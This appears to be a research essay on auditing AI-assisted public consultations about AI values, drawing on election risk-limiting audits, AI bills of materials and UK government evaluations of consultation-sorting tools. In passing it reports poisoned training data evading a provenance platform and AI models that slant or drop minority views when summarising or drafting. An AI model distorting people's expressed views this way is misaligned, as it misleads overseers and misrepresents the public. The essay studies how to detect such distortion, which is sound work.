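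Abak's protocol is useful mainly because it carefully defines what a record establishes at each of three levels of assurance. At the lowest level, the record is well formed and matches its own hash, but it could still be forged. At the next, the checker has also confirmed who signed it. At the highest, an independent witness has vouched for the latest entry, so nobody can have cut the log short before that entry. None of the levels establishes that the record is true. The protocol also keeps separate records for a decision, the instruction that follows, the action taken and its observed effect, because evidence of one is not evidence of the next. An auditor of value-setting could similarly distinguish between approving a rule, training a model on it and seeing the model follow it.

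The release passed all 54 of its own validation commands. An outside developer's separate program for checking records matched the expected result in 17 of 18 cases, and the project attributes the mismatch to an error in the expected result. The protocol is still experimental, and Abak has not yet shown that independently written programs for creating and checking records work together on the same version.

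These logs could cover a consultation up to the point where the developer adopts a rule. An auditor could then trace the rule into a model using an AI bill of materials, which lists the datasets, settings and software that went into training. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends identifying datasets by cryptographic reference, so that the bill doesn't expose the data. Similarly, the developer could include the final root of its consultation log in the bill.

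When a developer writes its own bill of materials, auditors have only its word that the bill is accurate. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the training platform write the bill. The platform runs the training job, hashes all inputs and outputs, and signs the result. This added about 0.4 seconds to jobs that took between 13 seconds and almost four minutes. To be trustworthy, the platform has to stop users from running their own code on it, and so far it handles only simple classification and regression tasks. A leading AI company would probably not accept such limits. The platform also doesn't check the quality of the data. According to the project's own threat analysis, poisoned or biased data in a valid format would escape detection. Ratings from people whom AI had already influenced would escape detection too.

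Allen and colleagues give three reasons why recording a model's training data on a blockchain provides little assurance about the model, and their argument applies to bills of materials too. A record that the developer used certain data doesn't prove that it did. Even someone who knew the data exactly couldn't predict the model's behaviour, because the training procedure and computing environment also affect it. And since most training involves randomness, an auditor who repeated it would get a somewhat different model and couldn't tell whether the developer's model came from the same process. A neutral platform like the one Vandendriessche and colleagues built can show which data went into training. Its signed record also includes a hash of the finished model, so an auditor can confirm, without repeating the training, that the developer's model came from the recorded run. But the record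 doesn't show how the model will behave, so the auditor still has to test whether the assistant follows the public's rule.

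## Election audits as a model for checking collective choices

A tamper-evident log can prove that the developer still has the answers people gave, but not that its AI sorted them correctly. Election officials face a similar problem, because software counts most American ballots and nobody can show that it is free of errors. Some states therefore have people check the reported winner against a random sample of paper ballots. The check works even if the counting software is faulty or malicious.

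### Software independence

*On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008) explains the principle of software independence, which Rivest and John Wack had proposed in 2006 and which underlies these audits. A voting system is software-independent if an unnoticed software fault can't change the result without leaving evidence that someone could find. A system fails this test if an adversary who can secretly replace any of its software could change the winner without leaving such evidence. The test also covers accidents, since a careless programmer can introduce the same faults.

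A touchscreen machine that stores votes only in its memory fails this test. When someone questions the result, officials can do little more than have the same machine report its stored votes again. A scanner that reads paper ballots passes because people can count the paper themselves, and so follow Rivest's maxim to "verify the election results, not the voting system."

He also separates a weak form of the property from a strong one. Under the weak form, people can detect that software changed the outcome but may have to hold the election again. Under the strong form, they can also work out the correct result from existing records. Suppose the fictional developer let respondents check the AI's labels for their answers and then deleted the answers. Complaints might expose a bad count, but only a new survey could correct it. If the developer kept the original answers as source records, people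 could reread them to correct the count.

Version 2.0 of the US voting system guidelines, adopted in 2021, includes software independence. When Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *A Declaration of Software Independence*, tried to write the definition in mathematical form, they found several gaps:

- It has no penalty for false alarms, so a system that rejected every result would qualify.
- It doesn't say how likely detection has to be. Suppose an audit compares one random ballot with its scan, and the software has altered 2% of the scans. The fraud is detectable, but the audit has only a 2% chance of detecting it.
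- It doesn't say who does the detecting. A system could qualify because one trusted official privately counts the paper, even though he could lie about what he found.
- It doesn't say which checks are available. A system might be software-independent only if auditors use a forensic method that is illegal or that nobody can afford.
- It doesn't define "software". Jamroga and colleagues use the word for whatever parts of the system we don't want to have to trust.

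Their own definition uses two error rates. Let ε be the highest chance that the checks reject a correct outcome, and δ the highest chance that they accept a wrong one, whatever the adversary does. Someone who ignored the evidence and rejected results by tossing a biased coin would get ε + δ = 1, so a useful audit needs

ε + δ < 1.

An election with securely stored, hand-marked ballots and a good sampling audit has an ε of zero, because the audit ends in a full hand count if the sample isn't convincing. Officials choose its δ in advance.

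### A compliance audit, then a risk-limiting audit

Paper ballots are evidence of an election's outcome only if someone checks them. Rivest and Virza, in *Software Independence Revisited*, endorse a framework from Philip Stark and David Wagner that they summarise as "evidence = auditability + auditing". One of its two parts is a compliance audit, in which officials establish whether the paper trail is complete and genuine. They might compare the seals on ballot boxes with photographs from the polling place, question everyone who had custody of a box, and match the number of ballots to the signatures in the poll book. These checks are needed because even a careful count can't show how people voted if someone could have swapped the ballots.

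The compliance audit for a consultation would use the log proofs and recruitment records described earlier. Election officials already use some of the same cryptography. For its audit of a June 2026 runoff, Georgia posted on social media a hash of the file containing the vote totals (Georgia Secretary of State, *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count*, 2026).

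The other part is a risk-limiting audit, a sampling check that caps the chance of confirming a wrong reported result. One version is BRAVO, which Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates published in 2012. Suppose officials report that a candidate won 60% of the vote against one opponent, and the law sets a risk limit of 5%. The auditor starts with the number 1 and draws ballots at random:

- For each ballot for the reported winner, she multiplies her number by 1.2, which is 60% divided by 50%.
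- For each ballot for the loser, she multiplies it by 0.8, which is 40% divided by 50%.
- If the number reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 5%, she stops and confirms the winner.
- If it never does, people count every ballot by hand, and their count replaces the machine's.

The number measures how many times more likely the sample is if the reported result is right than if the race was tied. After 90 ballots for the winner and 60 for the loser, it is about 20.5, so the audit can stop. If the report is right, an auditor will need about 150 ballots on average. She could finish after 17 if all of them were for the winner, but an unlucky sample could take several hundred.

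The threshold of 20 works because each multiplication is a fair bet if the election was really a tie. The number is equally likely to rise or fall by a fifth, so on average it stays the same. A gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets, never going into debt, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. If the reported winner actually lost, the bets are worse than fair and the chance is lower.

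#### What the 5% means

Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020), in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*, define the risk limit as the maximum chance that the audit will fail to correct the reported outcome if that outcome is wrong. The chance that a confirmed result is wrong also depends on how likely an error was before the audit. If an auditor thought the count was as likely wrong as right, an audit with a 5% risk limit that confirms the result lowers the probability of a wrong winner to at most about 5%. If she had been 90% sure the count was wrong, that probability could still be as high as 31% after the same audit.

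The 5% is also a maximum, and the audit approaches it only when the true result is nearly a tie. If the reported winner really got 45% of the vote, the chance that the audit confirms the wrong winner is at most 1 in 400. The guarantee covers who won, not the exact totals, and applies only to errors in counting genuine ballots.

#### Close results

A narrower victory takes much more work to confirm. At a reported 52%, the multipliers are 1.04 and 0.96, and the average sample rises to about 3,700 ballots. Auditors can check fewer ballots if the software has recorded how it read each one, because they can then compare individual readings with the paper. Appel and colleagues estimate that, with this method and a 5% risk limit, the number of ballots needed to confirm an accurate count is roughly 7 divided by the winning margin.

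| Reported share for the winner | BRAVO, average sample if the report is right | Comparing individual readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | about 40 | about 18 |
| 60% | about 150 | about 35 |
| 55% | about 600 | about 70 |
| 52% | about 3,700 | about 175 |

These numbers barely depend on how many people voted, so an audit of five million ballots needs about the same sample as an audit of fifty thousand. When the margin is tiny, though, sampling no longer saves work. In the 2020 presidential election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump in Georgia by 0.3%, so officials counted all of the roughly five million ballots by hand (Georgia Secretary of State, *Risk-Limiting Audit Report*, 2020). It was the largest hand count in US history, and it confirmed that Biden had won.

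### What these audits have found

All 50 states check their elections afterwards in some way, according to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*, but most have not used risk-limiting audits. Texas officials put the number of states with such audits at 16 when they launched their first statewide one in November 2026, according to *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026). They rolled 20 ten-sided dice in public to choose the ballots. The Democrat James Talarico had won the Senate race by 12 percentage points, so if the count was right, an audit that compared readings of individual ballots would need only about 60 of them.

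Georgia has recently run the most extensive audits. In July 2025, officials hand-counted 328 batches of ballots from a primary and confirmed the outcome, according to Georgia CEO's *Georgia's 2025 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2025). For the November 2026 midterms, they audited 20 contests at a 5% risk limit. They examined more than a million ballots, and 99.98% of the votes checked matched the machine count, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). Colorado's audit of the midterms found no discrepancies.

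These results are good evidence that scanners read ballots accurately, but they are little help in estimating how often an audit of AI-sorted opinions would fail, because a filled-in oval is much easier to interpret than a paragraph about euthanasia. People also make mistakes when they count by hand. In Georgia's 2020 hand count, the totals differed from the machine count by about 0.1%, and Good Morning America reported that officials had expected a difference of 1% to 1.5% based on earlier research.

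Confirmation hasn't persuaded everyone. Radcliffe quotes the podcaster Joe Oltmann, who said of the Texas audit that "a dice roll is not an audit" and wanted a hand count of the whole race. He is wrong about the dice, because random selection lets a small sample support a conclusion about every ballot. The former television correspondent Lara Logan wanted officials to check whether the voters were citizens, which no count of the ballots can show. A critic of an AI consultation could similarly ask whether the 1,000 respondents were real people, and the auditor would need to use the compliance audit to answer.

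### Auditing an AI's count of public answers

Suppose the developer drops its yes-or-no question and asks 1,000 people to write, in their own words, whether the assistant should give its opinion on contested moral questions. An AI system reads the answers and labels 600 as yes and 400 as no. Here the written answer takes the place of the ballot, and "yes" is the reported winner. The auditor could test the majority like this:

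1. Before anyone draws a sample, the developer publishes a commitment to the AI's label for every answer.
2. The auditor completes her compliance audit of the source records.
3. She selects answers at random, using a number that neither she nor the developer could control.
4. Two people read each selected answer without seeing the AI's label, and a third settles any disagreement.
5. She multiplies by 1.2 for a yes and by 0.8 for anything else, including an answer too vague to classify.
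6. If her number reaches 20, she confirms the majority. Otherwise, people read all 1,000 answers, and their count replaces the AI's.

If an answer takes a minute to read, one person can read 150 answers in two and a half hours. Reading all 1,000 would take about 17 hours, so a cautious developer could skip the sampling and have people read everything. If the reported majority were 52%, it would have to do that anyway, unless it compared individual labels, because the required sample of 3,700 is larger than the number of answers it has. Sampling saves much more time in a consultation the size of Anthropic's survey of 81,000 users, where reading every answer once would take 1,350 hours but the sample for a 60% majority would still be about 150.

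Jamroga and colleagues accept software in election audits because anyone can write their own version from the published method and compare results. Having another AI model read the sample would save the auditor time, but nobody can recreate a language model this way, because its makers can't fully specify how it should read a paragraph. The second model might also share the habits of the audited one, particularly if the same company trained both. In an audit of AI influence, "software" therefore has to include the auditor's own AI tools.

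Human readers make mistakes as well. If they misread one answer in ten at random, a true 60% majority will look like 58%, and the average sample needed rises from about 150 to about 250, which is still manageable. A consistent mistake is worse, because reading more answers doesn't remove it. If the instructions tell readers to count "it depends" as a yes, for example, a full reading would repeat the error 1,000 times. Election law defines which marks count as votes, and a consultation needs an equivalent rule, written before anyone sees the answers.

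The auditor also has to choose the right claim to test. In the earlier example, 150 of the 600 supporters wanted the assistant to set out the other side first, and the software dropped their condition. An audit of the yes answers would correctly confirm 60% support but miss this error. If the auditor instead multiplies by 1.2 only for people who support the rule without the condition, only 45% count as supporters. After 100 typical answers, her number would fall to about 0.02. The chance of wrongly confirming the rule is at most 1 in 400, so she would almost certainly go on to the full reading.

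### Rankings, summaries and drafted rules

Developers often want more from the public than a majority vote. An AI might rank several proposals, summarise what people said or draft a rule. An auditor can sometimes break these outputs into claims that can be checked like election results.

| AI output | What replaces the ballot | What replaces the winner | What replaces the full recount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
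| Ranking of proposals | Each person's answer about the proposals | "A has more support than B", and so on down the list | People read every answer and apply the same ranking formula |
| Summary | Each person's written reasons | Each claim about how many people said something | People read every answer and correct the summary |
| Drafted rule | Each person's response to the draft | "More than half accept this text" | The developer shows the draft to everyone who took part |

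The method suits rankings best. Suppose the AI reports that proposal A was the favourite of 400 people, B of 300, C of 160 and D of 140. To check the order, the auditor uses the same sample to run three audits, testing whether A beat B, B beat C and C beat D. She doesn't need a stricter limit for each audit, because if the order is wrong, at least one of the three claims is false, and a false claim has at most a 5% chance of passing. Confirming that A beat B would take roughly 420 answers, but confirming that C beat D would take all 1,000. If the developer is going to adopt only the top proposal, she should skip the contest for third place.

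A summary is harder to audit because it can mislead by omission even if every claim in it is true. An auditor can look for omissions if the protocol says what a summary must include, such as any concern that at least 5% of participants raised. If she reads a random sample of 60 answers, she has about a 95% chance of seeing a concern that 50 of the 1,000 people share, and she can then check whether the summary includes it. She has no similar test for emphasis. Two honest summaries could contain the same ten points, with privacy first in one and free speech first in the other, and reading every answer would not show which order was correct.

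The original answers can't serve as ballots for a drafted rule because nobody was voting on that text. The developer has to show the draft to a random sample of participants and ask whether they accept it. The auditor can guard against missing replies by counting them as no. If 90 of 150 people accept the draft, 30 reject it and 30 don't answer, her number still reaches 20.5. If the sample isn't convincing, the developer has to ask all 1,000 participants, some of whom may have changed their minds since the survey, a problem that a recount of ballots doesn't have.

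An AI that drafts a rule has a lot of influence even if participants vote to accept it. Suppose the AI could write ten different rules that most participants would accept, and it offers the one that gives assistants the most freedom. That rule would pass the audit. Jamroga and colleagues describe a version of this problem in elections where software breaks ties. Either winner is legitimate, so observers can't tell from one election whether the software always favours the same side. They suggest taking the choice away from the software, for instance by tossing a coin in public. Similarly, a developer could collect drafts from several sources and let participants choose, or draw lots among the drafts that most people accept.

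The method works only when a complete and careful human reading would produce an agreed answer. An election has a formula that turns ballots into a winner, and a ranking has one too if the developer fixes it beforehand, but no formula turns 1,000 paragraphs into a constitution. An auditor can still use sampling to test particular claims in the constitution, but she can't put a 5% limit on the chance that the whole text misrepresents the public.

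### When a machine makes the record

All of this assumes that the record shows what the person expressed. Many American polling places use ballot-marking devices, touchscreen computers that print a paper ballot for the voter to check and put in a scanner. Appel and colleagues point out that a hacked device could show a vote for A on the screen but print a vote for B. A hand count would then confirm the wrong result. Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues reach the same conclusion in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* This leaves the voter as the only person who can catch the change.

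Rivest had classified such devices as software-independent in 2008, on the assumption that enough voters would notice a wrong printout. Later studies tested this:

- Bernhard and colleagues set up machines in a library in Ann Arbor and altered the printouts. Voters missed more than 93% of the errors, according to University of Michigan's *Not enough voters detecting ballot errors and potential hacks, study finds* (2020).
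- Observers in a real polling place found that half the voters didn't look at their printouts. The others looked for an average of 3.9 seconds at a ballot with 18 contests, as Princeton CITP's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* describes.
- In a mock election, 76% of the voters who did examine their printouts noticed the changes. *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (2020) concludes that people mostly can check but mostly don't.
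- When researchers required people to check, they made 4 errors in 1,440 contests, the result behind *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (2022).

The last two results suggest that the failure is mainly one of attention, which officials can improve. But Appel and colleagues also object that a voter who notices a wrong printout can't prove the machine made the mistake, since nobody else saw what she touched. Officials can give her a new ballot, but they can't tell whether the machine was hacked, she forgot what she chose, or she is lying. They also can't repair the ballots of people who noticed nothing. Appel and colleagues therefore want voting systems to be contestable, so that a wrong outcome always produces evidence the public can see, and defensible, so that officials can prove that a correct outcome is correct. In their view, only hand-marked paper ballots meet both standards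 in practice.

*On the security of ballot marking devices* (2019) disputes this, arguing that officials could gain confidence in the devices through well-designed checks, and that the devices prevent some common errors, such as voting for two candidates in one contest. *Testing Cannot Tell Whether Ballot-Marking Devices Alter Election Outcomes* (2019) takes the opposite position in its title. Rivest had already warned that malicious software might detect a test on election day and work correctly until it is over.

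Georgia's May 2026 primary shows how a clean audit of machine-made records could mislead. About 98% of the ballots came from ballot-marking devices. A check of the ballot images found discrepancies on 16 of about 2 million machine-printed ballots and on 143 of about 44,000 hand-marked ones, according to Enhanced Voting's *Ballot Image Audit Report* (2026). The rate was about 400 times higher for hand-marked ballots because people make stray marks that printers don't. The comparison therefore measures how easily software can read each type of ballot. If a device had clearly printed the wrong name, the check would have counted the ballot as accurate.

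An AI system can act as a ballot-marking device in a consultation, for example by interviewing people and storing a paraphrase, translating their answers, or polishing their wording before they submit it. Suppose 480 of 1,000 people favour the assistant giving its opinion and 520 don't. An AI interviewer condenses each conversation into a sentence, asks the person to approve it and keeps only the sentence. In 41 cases it turns a no into a qualified yes, which creates a majority of 521 in favour. If respondents are as inattentive as the voters in Ann Arbor, about three of the 41 will object. Human readers could then check all 1,000 sentences and match the AI's count exactly. They might agree with the AI more often than they would if they were reading people's own untidy prose, so very high agreement shouldn't reassure an auditor until she knows who wrote the records.

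The best safeguard is to have people write or record their answers before any AI responds to them, and to keep those originals. This would make the consultation contestable, unlike elections with ballot-marking devices. A respondent who says "that isn't what I meant" could point to her own words, and an auditor could read them, since a survey answer needn't be as secret as a vote.

When AI has to help, perhaps with translation, the developer can measure how well people check its work. Jamroga and colleagues note that voters' checks give the public no evidence unless someone knows how many people checked, how well they did it, and whether their complaints would become public. A developer could plant errors in 50 randomly chosen summaries, one per person, count how many people notice, and then tell all 50 and correct the records. Three complaints about unplanted errors would suggest about four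 real errors if 40 of the 50 people noticed the planted ones, but nearly 40 if only four did.

### Should an audit ask why people answered as they did?

An election audit treats every genuine ballot as final. Rivest argues that software independence does not cover a touchscreen that displays one candidate's name slightly brighter than the others, because there is no correct outcome until the voter has chosen. Appel and colleagues regard a voter's intention as a psychological state that nobody else can observe directly. A voting system has to record the choice a voter expressed, regardless of how she came to make it.

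There are good reasons for value audits, like election audits, to stop at the answers people gave. An auditor who examined why people gave those answers would have to decide who had been persuaded improperly, and she could then discard a majority she disliked. If most people use AI assistants, she would nearly always find some AI influence to cite. She also couldn't do a recount, because there is no record of the answers people would have given without AI.

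Election audits can leave out persuasion partly because other institutions deal with it. Many countries make campaigns disclose their spending and keep campaigners away from polling stations. Rival parties answer one another's arguments, and the people who count the votes aren't normally candidates. An AI developer's consultation has none of these protections unless someone adds them.

A value audit should keep the election rule that every genuine answer counts in full, whatever influenced it, so that no auditor can overrule the people who took part. Unlike an election audit, it should also check for influences such as the brighter name. The developer controls the survey's wording and layout, and an auditor can check them with the randomised wording test described earlier.

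A separate statement should cover whether AI persuaded people before the survey, with its own evidence, chiefly experiments on how far AI moves opinions. Readers can compare those experiments with the tipping point calculated earlier, a net shift of 100 people, but that figure assumes 600 people really wrote yes. A risk-limiting audit can't establish that 600 did, because it confirms only that a majority wrote yes. To find the size of the majority, people would have to read all 1,000 answers or estimate the share from a separate random sample. If the only count comes from the AI, readers don't know how large the majority was, or whether there was one.

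## Comparing the process with and without AI

An auditor can use a risk-limiting audit to check whether people would confirm the majority an AI reported. She may also want to know how much difference AI made at each step of the consultation. She can rerun parts of the developer's process without AI, or with a different AI, and see whether the result changes, but she can't rerun the years in which respondents used AI assistants. Such a control comparison therefore lets her observe only a small part of what would have happened without AI.

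### Rerunning one step

In the simplest design, people and AI analyze the same source records. Suppose the developer's software labels 600 of the 1,000 respondents as unconditionally wanting the assistant to share its opinion. The auditor hires a team that has never seen the software's labels, and the team finds only 450 such respondents. Both counts come from the same records, so what respondents heard from AI before the survey can't explain the difference of 150.

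Before she attributes the difference of 150 to the software, she needs to know how much two human teams would differ. She hires a second team, which finds 465, and runs the software again, which gives 590. The difference between the two teams and the difference between the two runs are both small compared with 150, so the software probably reads the answers differently from people. If the second team had found 580, she could have concluded very little.

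She can also give the records to models from several developers. If two competitors' models return 460 and 470, the developer's result depends on its choice of model. This test takes little work, but it reveals only differences between models.

Some steps affect participants directly, so there are no finished records to process again. For these, the auditor can randomly assign participants to an AI-written or a human-written briefing, or to an AI or a human facilitator, much as she did to test the question's wording. If people discuss the issue in groups, she has to randomise whole groups. Members influence one another, so 1,000 people in groups of five provide less information than 1,000 people answering alone. Their answers are worth

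n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent answers, where n is the number of people, m is the group size and ρ measures how alike members' answers are. If ρ is 0.2, the 1,000 people count as about 556, and the margin of error on the difference between two halves of the sample grows from about six percentage points to eight.

All these designs measure the effect of AI inside the process, and only for the task and model the auditor tested.

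### OpenAI's two methods

OpenAI made a comparison like this in its 2025 study, trying two ways of turning participants' rankings into proposed changes to the Model Spec. It focused on where those rankings differed most from those of its Model Spec Ranker, a model that ranked the same answers according to the Spec.

In the fully automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed changes. OpenAI then used the ranker to select the proposals that improved agreement with participants. OpenAI gave the reasoning model either large batches of conversations, which could reveal broad patterns, or single conversations, which could reveal subtler ones. The two sets of proposals overlapped substantially. In the human-first method, a researcher reviewed participants' preferences as a whole and wrote the proposals.

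In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, an important point that the automated method missed. This may be because the method kept changes that improved overall agreement, and a concern that arises in one conversation barely affects an average. OpenAI also found that the researcher's approach left more room for creative thinking but would not work well with many more participants.

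The automated method could also produce different results from the same public views if the base model changed, because the ranker has to interpret the Spec. Suppose most participants prefer an answer that argues only one side when a user asks for that. If one ranker interprets the Spec as already favouring this answer, there is no disagreement to fix. If another interprets it as requiring both sides, the method proposes an amendment.

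The comparison is limited evidence of AI's effect, because models had written the answers and checked the researcher's proposals even in the human-first method. OpenAI gives one example of a difference between the two methods and doesn't report how often they agreed. It also doesn't say whether a second researcher would have proposed the same changes.

### People against software in public consultations

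The UK government has compared AI with people on a much larger scale. Its consultations sometimes receive more than 100,000 responses. Officials have developed tools that propose a list of themes, let staff revise it, and then mark which themes each response mentions.

Evaluators usually score this marking with F1. It combines precision, the share of the software's themes that a human reader also chose, with recall, the share of the reader's themes that the software found:

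F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the software marks themes A and B and the reader marks A, B and C, precision is 1, recall is two-thirds and F1 is 0.8.

*Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the Incubator for AI, a government AI team, tested a tool called Consult on a consultation about health and disability benefits. In the test, 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses. Consult's agreement with a single reviewer scored 0.816, compared with 0.710 for agreement between two reviewers. The Incubator concluded that Consult's marking was at least as good as a human process. The UK government had earlier reported a score of 0.76 for Consult's first live evaluation, in Scotland.

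The design doesn't support that conclusion, because every reviewer started from Consult's marking and changed what seemed wrong. If the software got 40% of responses wrong and each reviewer independently corrected only 30% of the errors, each reviewer would leave 88% of responses unchanged, but two reviewers would match each other on only about 83%. The software would then appear to agree with people better than they agree with one another.

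Consult's reviewers engaged with the task, making more than 25,000 changes and spending longer on longer responses. But they left 73% of responses unchanged, with a median time of 19 seconds each, and nobody knows what they would have marked on a blank form. On responses from an organised campaign, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers in one round, then about 0.86 against a single reviewer in the next. The jump might be due to better themes or to a reviewer who was less inclined to make changes.

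The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) includes a better control. In what the department calls a blind comparison, people marked the responses to 11 questions without seeing CAT's marking. The department also tested CAT in live consultations, where researchers saw and corrected its marking.

| Comparison | Did people start from the AI's marking? | F1 |
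| --- | --- | --- |
| CAT and people, 11 questions | No | 0.75 |
| CAT and people, 7 questions | Yes | 0.93 |
| Consult and one reviewer | Yes | 0.82 |
| Two Consult reviewers | Yes | 0.71 |

CAT also found 75% of people's themes in the blind comparison and 90% in the live one, where people saw the AI's work first. That may explain only part of the gap, because the questions were different and the department upgraded its models over the same period. Still, an auditor who wants to know what people would have done alone should rely on the blind figures.

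Even the blind comparison has no perfect standard to measure CAT against. Crowd workers helped to produce some of the human marking, and an AI judged whether CAT's themes matched people's. About half of CAT's themes had no match, and the department couldn't tell how many of these CAT had invented and how many were real themes that people had missed. Where the department could also measure how well people agreed with one another, CAT generally agreed with them at least as well.

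A good score on one step doesn't guarantee a good final result. In CAT's blind marking test, people supplied the list of themes. The department cites an experiment by Francis and colleagues (2024) in which a model had to find the themes and then mark them. The best F1 was 0.45, because a model can't mark a theme it failed to find.

An auditor should also check whether the score covers what matters for the rule. The differences between Consult and its reviewers moved themes by an average of only half a place in the ranking, but the Incubator excluded themes that fewer than 5% of responses mentioned from this comparison. If 40 of 1,000 people warned that an assistant's opinions could harm vulnerable users, software could miss the warning without affecting the result.

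### Summaries and minority views

Summaries are a harder test because a model has to decide what to leave out. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers asked 1,000 Americans about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI was changing their lives. They also asked whether people thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. Eighteen models summarised the answers, and a separate model, trained on human ratings, scored how well each summary represented each person, from 0 to 1.

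Every model represented people who saw themselves as a minority less well than it represented everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the best and worst models' overall scores differed by about 0.07. When the researchers split people at random instead, the gap was at most 0.002, so the difference in group size doesn't explain the result.

The experiment had no human-written summaries, so it can't show that AI treats minorities worse than a human summariser would. A tired official might also overlook unusual views. The scoring model's ratings correlated only moderately with people's, at about 0.48. An auditor could address both problems by having people summarise the same answers and asking respondents with minority views to rate the human and AI summaries without knowing which is which.

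An auditor can also keep the model and change the procedure. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) reports that summarising a debate in stages reduces the bias caused by where a contribution appears. If a developer's software favours the answers that come first in its input, comparing procedures might reveal a remedy that doesn't require replacing the model.

### AI as a mediator

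AI can also take part while people are still forming their views. The best-known test involved the Habermas Machine, a system that Google DeepMind researchers described in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that 5,734 UK residents took part. In small groups, they wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

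*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how the system turns these opinions into a group statement. One model drafts, for example, 32 candidates. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and the software counts the predicted rankings as votes. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and that groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, and found that the simulated vote contributed most to people's approval. An auditor could test the parts of a developer's software in the same way.

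The most useful finding for an audit of capture is that the first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minorities more weight than their share. The opposite happened with summaries, so an auditor can't assume that a bias she finds in one task will appear in another.

Participants' approval doesn't show that a statement is faithful to their views. People may prefer a vague statement because it offends nobody. *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes* (Cohen and Kugelberg, 2025) also suggests that people may trust an AI mediator because they see it as objective, without understanding the choices its designers made. An auditor can separate the effect of the text from the effect of the mediator's reputation by varying who writes a statement and who participants believe wrote it.

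*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) varied the label in this way. Across two experiments, about 4,400 people discussed the use of AI in healthcare for ten minutes in groups of four or five. In some groups, a bot called Alex added missing arguments after two, five and eight minutes. Alex broadened the range of arguments even when it was labeled as an AI. However, the control groups received no extra arguments, so the experiments don't compare the AI with a human moderator.

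An extra condition can separate the effect of the AI from the benefit of stopping to think. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) assigned participants to one of three conditions before a group discussion: no preparation, written instructions for reflecting on the issue, or reflection with an AI. Comparing the AI with the written instructions isolates what the AI adds, whereas comparing it with no preparation measures both effects together.

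### Human analysts who quietly use AI

A human control is useful only if the people in it work without AI. Sorting 1,000 paragraphs is tedious, and an analyst can paste them into a chatbot in seconds. If analysts secretly do this for a share s of the answers, and their chatbot sorts like the software under audit, then

measured difference = (1 − s) × true difference.

In the fictional consultation, the true difference was 150 people. If analysts used AI for 40% of the answers, the auditor would measure a difference of only 90. If they used it for all the answers, she would measure no difference, and the developer could advertise perfect agreement between people and AI.

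She can have analysts work in a supervised room on computers without internet access, and avoid paying them by the answer, because that would reward speed. She can also plant some answers that the audited software is known to misread. If the analysts make the same unusual mistakes as the software, she has reason to suspect they had help from AI.

Even honest analysts may have used AI at work for years and picked up its way of grouping ideas. If so, the comparison shows what people do when they aren't using AI, but not what they would do if AI had never influenced them.

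### Different models with the same bias

A competitor's model avoids the problem of dishonest analysts, but two models can make the same mistake. All 18 models in the summary experiment were weak on minority views. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that models from several families also introduced directional bias when they drafted or improved text on contested topics. If two models drop the condition that 150 people attached to their yes, an auditor who compares the models' counts will find no difference.

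Taking a majority vote among models doesn't necessarily help. If three models each misread 10% of answers independently, the majority will be wrong on only 2.8%, but if they all misread the same 10%, it will be wrong on all of those.

Models may also share a tendency to leave out personal experience. *DOCKET* (2026) compared comments that language models wrote on proposed US regulations with comments from the public. About 60% of the models' claims concerned procedure, compared with 16% of the public's, and only 0.8% of the models' claims drew on experience. A developer that used one model to simulate public comments and another to check them might never notice the omission.

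When models disagree with each other or with people, the cause may be their instructions rather than the models. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* examined a feature on X that uses Grok to explain posts, found a pro-life bias on posts about abortion, and traced it to one part of the instructions X gave the model. An auditor should therefore rerun a step with different instructions as well as different models.

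### A control that changes during the study

An auditor may also depend on the developer for her control condition. A dispute over Meta's experiments during the 2020 US election shows how this can undermine a comparison, even when researchers are free to publish their findings.

Meta let academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess and colleagues gave a random group of consenting users a feed with the newest posts first from late September to late December 2020, and compared them with users who kept the usual algorithmic feed. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed. The researchers suggested that algorithms might not be the root cause of problems such as polarisation.

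But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the algorithmic feed during the experiment, to make untrustworthy news less visible around the election. Using other data from Meta, they estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24%. If the emergency changes caused that entire fall and affected only the algorithmic feed, the usual algorithm would have reduced the untrustworthy share by about 22%, not 41%.

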